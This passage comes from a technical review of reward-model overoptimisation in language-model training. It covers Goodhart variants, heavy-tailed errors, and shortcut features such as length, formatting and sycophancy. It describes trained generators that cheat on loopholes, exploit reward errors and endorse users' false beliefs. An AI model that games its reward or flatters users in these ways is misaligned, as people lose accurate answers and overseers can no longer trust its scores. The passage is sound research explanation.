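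Sampling more answers per prompt made cheating start earlier. The GRPO arithmetic may explain this. A group of 64 is about four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain a rare output, and the advantage of the only high-scoring answer in a group grows from 3.9 to 7.9. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks only how often each prompt leads to correct, cheating or other answers, and how sampled answers change those rates. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the median onset of cheating in a larger model under new settings with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs with the target settings had an error of 23.5%. So a fairly simple model of sampling and reinforcement captures much of the timing, at least for these loopholes.

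In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used PPO with a learned reward model and no KL penalty to train a small language model to combine given numbers into a target. Accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps, then fell below its starting level as the generator moved to outputs unlike any the reward model had seen. The same generator kept improving when an exact checker supplied the reward, which suggests that the decline came from the reward model's errors rather than from long training.

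### Loss of variety

Optimisation narrows a generator's output even when the reward is correct. Without a KL penalty, the highest average score comes from producing the single top-scoring output every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a repetitive generator isn't necessarily exploiting an error in the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this narrowing to the objective of maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

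In theory, a generator trained with a penalty never collapses completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum gives every output some probability, as long as the reference model does. This guarantee is weak, since a generator that produced ordinary outputs only 0.5% of the time could still satisfy it. The formula for the optimum also implies that two outputs with equal scores keep their relative frequencies from the reference model, but a real generator may be unable to represent that optimum.

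*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with tiny models that choose each token by looking only at the one before. Valid outputs earned a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0, so the objective didn't favour any valid output over another. Across eight random starting models, training raised the share of valid outputs from between 25% and 42% to nearly 100%, but almost eliminated variety. Such simple models can't both avoid every invalid output and keep the full range of valid ones, so training settled on a few safe outputs.

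A larger penalty preserves more variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that it also lowers accuracy on the training tasks. Losing variety makes it harder for a generator to recover from a spike, because even with a corrected reward model, training can't reinforce good answers that the generator no longer samples.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

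Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reward model may have seen only short and medium answers, among which longer was better, and go on raising its scores for enormously long ones.
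- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own manipulates the proxy.

Reward spikes are mainly a case of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this category into cases where the world itself behaves differently at the extremes and cases where the proxy was fitted to too few observations. A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text are the second kind. Goodhart categories often overlap, though. For example, padding an answer to 5,000 words is both causal and extremal.

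Gao and colleagues thought extremal effects were mostly responsible for the eventual fall in gold reward. They expected regressional and causal effects to make gains smaller than the proxy predicted, but not to reverse them. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because they judged their 2022 models too weak to adopt such strategies.

### Why ordinary noise can't make quality fall

The claim that regressional effects don't reverse gains rests on a formula. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normally distributed, then among outputs with proxy reward p,

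expected X = mean(X) + (p − mean(X) − mean(Z)) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose both means are zero, Var(X) is 3 and Var(Z) is 1. Outputs with a proxy reward of 4 then have an average gold reward of 3, and outputs with a proxy reward of 8 average 6. The gap between proxy and gold reward grows from 1 to 2, but the gold reward keeps rising. Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, a high proxy reward is evidence that both are high. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. They did observe the gold reward falling, so either their reward models had a different kind of noise or something besides noise caused the fall.

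Allowing the error to depend on quality doesn't change this much, provided the two remain jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out this case. The fraction becomes (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / Var(X + Z), which is the same at every level of the proxy. It can be negative, but then higher proxy scores predict lower quality even among ordinary outputs. So if optimising against a reward model first raises quality and later lowers it, quality and error can't be jointly normal.

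Rare, large errors are one such pattern. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals quality, except that one output in every thousand, chosen at random, gets 100 extra points. If we keep only outputs scoring above 1, their average quality is 1.5. Raising the cutoff to 2 increases the average to 2.3, but it drops to 1.9 at a cutoff of 3 and to 0.1 at a cutoff of 4, because nearly all the remaining outputs are random ones that got the bonus. Average quality then stays near zero until the cutoff approaches 100. Random spikes can thus wipe out all the gains from selection, but quality falls below its starting level only if the outputs in the spikes are worse than average, as in the three-output example.

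### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues prove general theorems about this pattern. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If error and quality are independent, and error has a heavy tail while quality has a sufficiently lighter one, raising the cutoff eventually brings average quality back to its starting level. A very high score is then almost always due to an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law, quality and score become negatively correlated among the very highest scores.

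A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. As the earlier example of ever rarer and larger errors illustrated, a heavy tail lets average reward rise without limit at almost no cost in KL divergence. The proof constructs a generator that achieves this:

1. Pick a high score t, and let P(t) be the reference model's chance of exceeding it.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Each raised output scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward.
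3. The KL divergence is then at most about (c/t) × log(1/P(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t increases, however large c is. A generator this close to the reference model has almost the same average quality, as long as quality itself has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this combination of enormous reward and no improvement in quality.

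The theorem proves that such generators exist, but training might not lead to them. According to the paper, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could leave room for real improvement. No real reward model has a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum. The theorem matters in practice if scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

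Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones. If the errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal generator's average quality grow without bound.

The roughly normal scores they found for a chat model's answers fit this case. They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models. Scores from the one based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal. For the other, Starling 7B-alpha, one check suggested a heavy tail and another didn't. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, though heavy tails in error and quality could cancel.

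If tails are light and independence holds, harder optimisation should keep improving outputs, which contradicts what Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

The paper's own counterexample shows how much its result depends on error being independent of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one point of average quality are scored with a normal error of variance 4, and all others are scored accurately. At every level of quality the errors are light-tailed and average zero, so the reward model looks unbiased. Yet the most extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because only those can receive a large positive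 error, and the average quality of outputs scoring above a cutoff returns to zero as the cutoff rises.

When a reward model's errors depend on output quality, stronger selection can lower quality as well as cancel the gains. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the error is heavy-tailed, quality can't fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur on the lowest-quality outputs. As selection tightens, average quality falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because in their model a given large error then implies even lower quality. The heaviness of the tail is therefore not a simple measure of danger when errors and quality are linked.

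Such a link is plausible for language models because an answer has limited space, and text that flatters the reader or repeats a favoured phrase displaces useful content. How strong the link is in real reward models remains an open question, and it can't be settled by looking only at the tail of the scores.

One remedy is to limit the score. In the three-output example, capping proxy reward at 2 reduces the spike's share at β = 0.5 from 96.3% to 0.9% and raises mean true value from −2.82 to 1.67. This works because the cap happens to equal the score of the best real output. A lower cap would hide differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains and losses.

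### Errors at the top of the range

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which errors do the most damage when a reward model puts outputs in the wrong order. They measured true reward on a scale where the reference model's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an output at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the reference model produces. The proxy uses the same even scale but may rearrange the outputs. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of the optimal generator depends only on β and not on the errors. Its average true reward is

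∫ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1)), for u from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true position of the outputs that the proxy places at u. The exponential weight decides which mistakes matter. With β at 0.1, the top tenth of the proxy's ranking gets 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%.

They compared a proxy that reverses the order of the best outputs ("top wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst ("worst wrong"). Applying the formula to a reversal of half the range gives these average true rewards:

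| β | KL divergence (nats) | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under weak optimisation, a proxy that misgrades the worst outputs is hard to tell apart from one that misgrades the best. As β falls and optimisation strengthens, mistakes among the worst outputs stop mattering, but mistakes among the best erase nearly all the improvement over the reference model's average of 0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

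In both of these cases, good outputs still score above bad ones, and the errors only reorder outputs within one half. A spike puts bad outputs at the top. Suppose the proxy swaps the best 1% of outputs with the worst 1% and ranks the other 98% perfectly. The formula then gives an average true reward of 0.81 at β = 0.1, 0.59 at β = 0.02 and 0.36 at β = 0.01, the last of which is well below the starting average. So the errors that matter are those among the outputs the proxy ranks highest, whatever their real quality.

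The theorem assumes that outputs of equal true quality always get equal scores, but a real reward model may overrate one piece of gibberish and correctly reject another. The even scale also rules out scores far above the rest, so the theorem doesn't cover heavy tails. It still implies that a reward model trained on the reference model's samples has the fewest comparisons where it most needs to be accurate, because the reference model rarely produces outputs near the top of the range.

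## Shortcut features in preference data

A shortcut feature is a surface trait that predicts which answer raters chose but isn't what makes an answer good. Common examples are length, bullet points, flattery and apologies. A generator can exploit a reward model's errors on these features without finding a rare output, by doing more of something it already does often, such as writing long answers. Shortcuts usually make the reward rise gradually with the trait across many answers, rather than sharply for a few unusual ones. The KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of exploitation because answers with the trait are already common under the reference model.

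A shortcut passes from raters' choices to the comparison data, then to the reward model, and then to the generator. Its influence can grow at each of the four stages.

### Three origins

Raters may prefer the trait itself, for example by picking the answer with bullet points when two answers have the same content. Or the trait may only accompany quality in the data. If experts write accurate answers and also use technical terms, raters who choose for accuracy will end up choosing jargon. Or the reward model may introduce a link that the labels don't support.

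Counting preference labels can't distinguish a preference for a feature from a preference for something that often accompanies it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 conversations in which users of the website Chatbot Arena had compared answers from two language models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Users may have liked the length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

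Pairs of answers that differ in only one trait give better evidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrite them again without the trait, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same answers. All four models had learned from the same collection of comparisons, so the researchers could also check 2,500 of those comparisons for these traits.

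The preferences for the five traits seem to have different origins. When only one answer in a training comparison had list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the reward models scored the structured answer higher 89.5% of the time, and people favoured it about as often, so people do seem to like lists. Raters also chose the answer with jargon slightly more often in the training data (54.4%), but people favoured jargon less in the controlled pairs. One would expect this if better answers in the training data had tended to contain jargon, although Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may notice a trait more when it is isolated. Vagueness fits neither pattern, because people's choices were related to it in much the same way in both datasets, yet the reward models favoured vague answers far more often than people did.

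Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three judges in about 39% of pairs. That figure overstates their errors. If each judge independently picks the answer with some trait 65% of the time, a reward model that has learned this preference perfectly will score that answer higher in every pair. The majority of the three judges will pick it in only 72% of pairs, so the reward model will disagree with them in the other 28%. But disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which would happen only by chance if the reward models had correctly learned the majority preference.

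Traits can also enter a dataset by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a training set in which the chosen answers happened to be longer and contain more hedging words. After training on this set, the correlation between the reward model's preferences and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on a separate test. The model's scores already had a correlation of 0.34 with length before this training.

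### How a mild majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model fits this by giving long answers a bonus of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The optimal generator then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.62/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 490-fold, so a generator that wrote long answers half the time now writes them 99.8% of the time.

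| β | Odds multiplied by | Long answers, starting from 50% | Long answers, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 65.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 77.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 95.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 99.8% | 96.3% |

The reward model predicts the raters' choices exactly, so it has no error here. At β = 1, a generator that starts from an even split reproduces the raters' split, and any smaller β exaggerates it. Moving from 50% to 99.8% adds only 0.68 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.07 at β = 0.1, and raises the average reward by 0.31.

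Best-of-n can exaggerate a preference even more, because it uses only the order of the scores. If half of all answers are long and best-of-n picks from 16 equally good ones, the chance that none is long is 1 in 65,536. It therefore picks a long answer almost every time, whether 65% or 51% of raters prefer long answers.

The length bonus matters most when the generator's answers are close in quality. If raters would choose a short answer over a rival of the same length 80% of the time, the short answer leads by 1.39 points. Against an equally good but long rival, the 0.62-point bonus reduces that lead to 0.77. A short answer that starts with a lead of less than 0.62 scores below the long one.

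### Separating quality from the trait

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes a flawed reward as a weighted sum:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the answer's true quality, s measures a spurious trait, and α is the weight on quality, between 0 and 1. With this reward, the formula for the optimal generator multiplies each output's probability by exp(αq/β), which favours good answers, and by exp((1 − α)s/β), which favours the trait. Reducing β strengthens both effects.

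What happens to quality depends on how the trait and quality are related among the reference model's outputs. If they are independent, the trait factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels out. Quality then improves as it would under an accurate reward with the larger penalty β/α. The generator still acquires the trait, but its answers don't get worse. If the highest values of the trait occur in poor answers, strong optimisation can reduce quality, as in an example with three outputs:

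| Output | Reference probability | Quality q | Trait s | Reward r, with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average quality is 0.743 and reward has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, which makes the reward look reliable even though C, the worst output, scores 0.02 points higher than A. As the penalty weight β falls, training first replaces B with A, and average quality rises to about 0.86 near β = 0.035. When the penalty is weak enough, C's small lead causes it to replace A, so average quality drops below its starting level once β is under about 0.008 and then approaches 0.4.

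Gans also proves that when people weight several criteria differently, a generator trained hard on one weighting does worse than a system that learns which weighting applies and then picks the best output. In the length example, 35% of choices favoured the shorter answer, but the trained generator almost never writes one. Keeping the original generator and selecting among its answers for each user would keep shorter answers available, but it would require producing several answers each time.

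### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiments on length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three kinds of comparison: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificial comparisons of chat replies (RLCD). To measure how much of the reward increase came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target.

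| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

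The 2% figure for WebGPT is based on few comparable answers, because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share was 15%, which is still small. Stack answers were already near the maximum length at the start, so there was less reward to gain by making them longer.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. Language models judged the win rates, and their bias toward longer answers may explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because the length-only generator for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens and won more often than the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the generator reached the target length by giving more detail. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on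 RLCD. Length can therefore be a useful training reward for a while, even though it is a poor definition of a good answer.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easy to isolate because a program or a language model can remove it without changing the words. For each of several formats, Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers, one with the format and one without. An unbiased scorer should favour each version about half the time. The table shows how often four scorers favoured the formatted version.

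| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

These rates measure how consistently a scorer favours a format, not how large a bonus it gives. Even a tiny bonus would produce a rate of 100% if nothing else differed.

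Very little data is enough to create such a bias. The researchers removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured lists in 51% of tests. The rate rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, about a hundred pairs at most, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Real comparisons would probably teach the same bias less efficiently, because they differ in many ways at once, while the added pairs differed only in format.

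The bias then spread to generators. For each of 59,000 prompts, a language model wrote five answers and a reward model scored them. The researchers trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. Before this training, the model already used bold text and lists often, and training with any of the four reward models made it use them more. The training comparisons for one of those reward models contained neither format. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both argue that the model learns to add formatting sooner because this is much easier than improving the content.

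### Agreement and apologies

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it mathematically from raters to generators. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the reference model's chance of agreeing with it. For the optimal generator,

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

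M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement rises if M_agree is larger than M_correct. Agreement hardly changes if p, the reference model's probability of agreeing, is close to zero, so a model that almost never endorses a falsehood is fairly safe from having that endorsement amplified.

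With a large β, training favors whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. With a smaller β, the highest-scoring answers of each kind dominate, and the direction can reverse. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and its agreeing answers all score 1. Nine-tenths of its corrections score 0 and the rest score 5, so corrections average only 0.5. At β = 5 the agreement rate rises slightly, to 51%, but at β = 1 it falls to 15%, because training shifts probability toward the corrections that score 5. Lowering β can instead turn a fall in agreement into a rise if corrections have the higher average but a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

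Shapira and colleagues then ask which labels would give agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They take every pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average if a few of them lose overwhelmingly.

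Raters could favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to this bias, it should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers than when an independent labeller does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of several thousand prompts containing a mistaken belief or a challenge to an earlier answer, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction in most cases. Results were similar for three public reward models of very different sizes. When the researchers applied best-of-n to answers from another language model, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement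 had scored higher and decreased on the others.

This supports the theory, though the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, so some match was likely. The researchers also produced the two kinds of answer by giving the language model different instructions and didn't control for length or tone, so some of the measured bias may be towards an encouraging style. A generator trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the model it started from, which is closer to the outcome that matters.

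Evidence on whether raters are to blame is mixed. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. By contrast, when Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled pairs of answers, people chose the flattering one only about half the time, and reward models favoured it no more often than people did. The two studies measured different things, since praising a question isn't the same as endorsing a falsehood. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges favoured the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time. Using AI judges to avoid raters' biases, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy, may therefore strengthen the preference for flattery.

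Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. These inflated scores led the generator to apologise more and more until training collapsed. The paper gives no measurements for this case, so the example shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

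A model can easily apologise without correcting a mistake. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how language models respond when a user disputes their claims. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that apologised and in 68.1% of those that didn't. The apology rate rose from 22.5% to 42.4% as the challenges got stronger. The study didn't investigate whether reward models caused this, but it suggests that a scorer that treats an apology as evidence of a corrected mistake will often be wrong.

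### What ensembles reveal

Averaging reward models shrinks the errors unique to each model, but it doesn't remove a shortcut they all learned from the labels. Suppose five reward models each add the same 0.62-point bonus for length and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to 0.45, but the bonus is still 0.62. The average is more accurate overall, and length accounts for a larger part of its remaining error.

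Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, lower an answer's score when the reward models score it differently. This works against an error that only one model makes. When the models share a shortcut, they agree, so the answer keeps its bonus. Taking the lowest of the five scores wouldn't help either, because all five include the bonus. Shared errors are also why the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

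Averaging scorers might remove some format biases but not others. In format tests by Zhang and colleagues, six of the seven scorers favoured bold text at least 77% of the time. The rates for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%, so averaging these scorers would cancel much of the emoji bias but leave most of the bias towards bold. The scorers were trained on different datasets, which suggests that raters and AI judges widely prefer bold text, and that adding more reward models of the same general kind won't remove the bias.

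### Removing a shortcut

The right remedy depends on where the shortcut came from. If the reward model learned a link between the trait and quality that isn't in the preference data, removing the link does no harm. If the trait accompanied quality in the data, removing the link should help as long as the reward model can still detect quality. If raters really prefer the trait, removing the link overrules them, so developers need some reason to think that the raters would choose differently on reflection or that the generator's outputs show more of the trait than raters want.

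Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this eliminated the positive correlation between score and length, which had been 0.72, but the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Some loss was inevitable because the held-out comparisons still favoured longer answers, but the size of the drop suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. A form of data augmentation worked better, reducing the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

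Deleting examples has similar limits. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any bold text still favoured bold text in 57.5% of tests, and the filtering removed a substantial part of the data. Correcting one bias can also leave or worsen another. OffsetBias, in the table of format biases, is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, but its preference for lists is 84%, up from 68.5% for FsfairX.

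Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given trait, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the average gap between how often reward models favoured a trait and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The models' disagreement with people's majority votes fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

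Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't favoured these traits more than people did before the correction, so it overshot. The method makes this likely because it adds the trait only to losing answers, which trains the reward model to penalise the trait rather than ignore it. Adding the trait to winning answers as well would be more neutral. The researchers didn't train generators against the corrected models, so the effect on the generators' outputs is unknown.

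Another approach leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a penalty for the trait during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a prompt with a false belief:

penalty = β × log(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the length example, the equivalent penalty is 0.62, which cancels the bonus exactly. The penalty has to be accurate, because a small β also amplifies any error in it. At β = 0.1, a penalty that is 0.1 too small raises the share of long answers from 50% to 73%, and one that is 0.1 too large lowers it to 27%. To penalize agreement with false beliefs, developers also need a program that detects when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Training may then lead the generator to answers that the program misclassifies, such as ones that support the belief through selective framing. Shapira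 and colleagues didn't test their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

Length penalties have had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length directly, the reward increased only on RLCD, where answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, with a win rate of 45%. Rescaling the rewards cut them to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49%, so most of the extra length on that dataset was unnecessary. On RLCD, the same rescaling lowered the win rate to 41%. The judges may have favoured longer answers, which would make all these interventions look worse than they were.

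Huang and colleagues update the reward model throughout training, using the generator's internal activations as an additional input. On a chat benchmark, this raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or 2.9 to 6.1 points after a correction for length. Each update labels the answer that the reward model scores highest as better and the one it scores lowest as worse. If the reward model scores apologies too highly, these labels will tend to repeat the mistake. The method therefore seems better suited to adapting the reward model to a changing generator than to removing a shortcut learned from the original data.

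*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking which answer is better mixes agreement with quality. This is right about more data of the same kind, since a million further comparisons would only make the estimate of the 65% preference for length more precise. But the argument goes too far if it covers every kind of comparison, because the purpose-built pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues are also preference data, and they changed the reward models' biases considerably. Asking about specific qualities may also help. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately before the grades were averaged. They also found that ArmoRM, which scores several such qualities, had little bias towards lists or emojis,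 although it favoured bold text in 98% of tests.

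## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

Early in training, a flawed reward model can still be useful because most changes that raise its score also improve the answers. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward or true preference falls.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, replacing human labellers with their gold model, which always labelled the answer it scored higher as the winner. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 labelled pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the reference model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward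 to a standard deviation of 1.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so they plotted the gold reward against its square root, d. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α measures how much each unit of distance gains early on, and β measures how quickly the gains shrink. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails at the very start of training. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

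### Where the peak lies

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / (2β), with a gold reward of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples per prompt. It falls back to its starting value at d = 5, which is 25 nats. Getting that far would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n with these constants would never lose all its gains in practice.

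With α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.89 when d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The gains are gone at about 400 nats, and a lack of samples doesn't stop a long run from getting that far.

The exponential makes the reinforcement-learning peak far more sensitive to β than the best-of-n peak. Reducing β by a tenth moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 7.7 nats and the reinforcement-learning peak from 55 to 106 nats.

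### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed as the proxy's parameter count grew, but β fell smoothly. The peak formula implies that even a modest fall in β lets training go much further before quality declines.

More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

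The generator's size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

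The KL penalty acted like early stopping because the gold reward depended only on how far the generator had moved, with or without the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The penalty is still useful in practice because it halts the drift without requiring a gold reward, which developers outside such experiments don't have.

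Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher.

### Retraining the reward model

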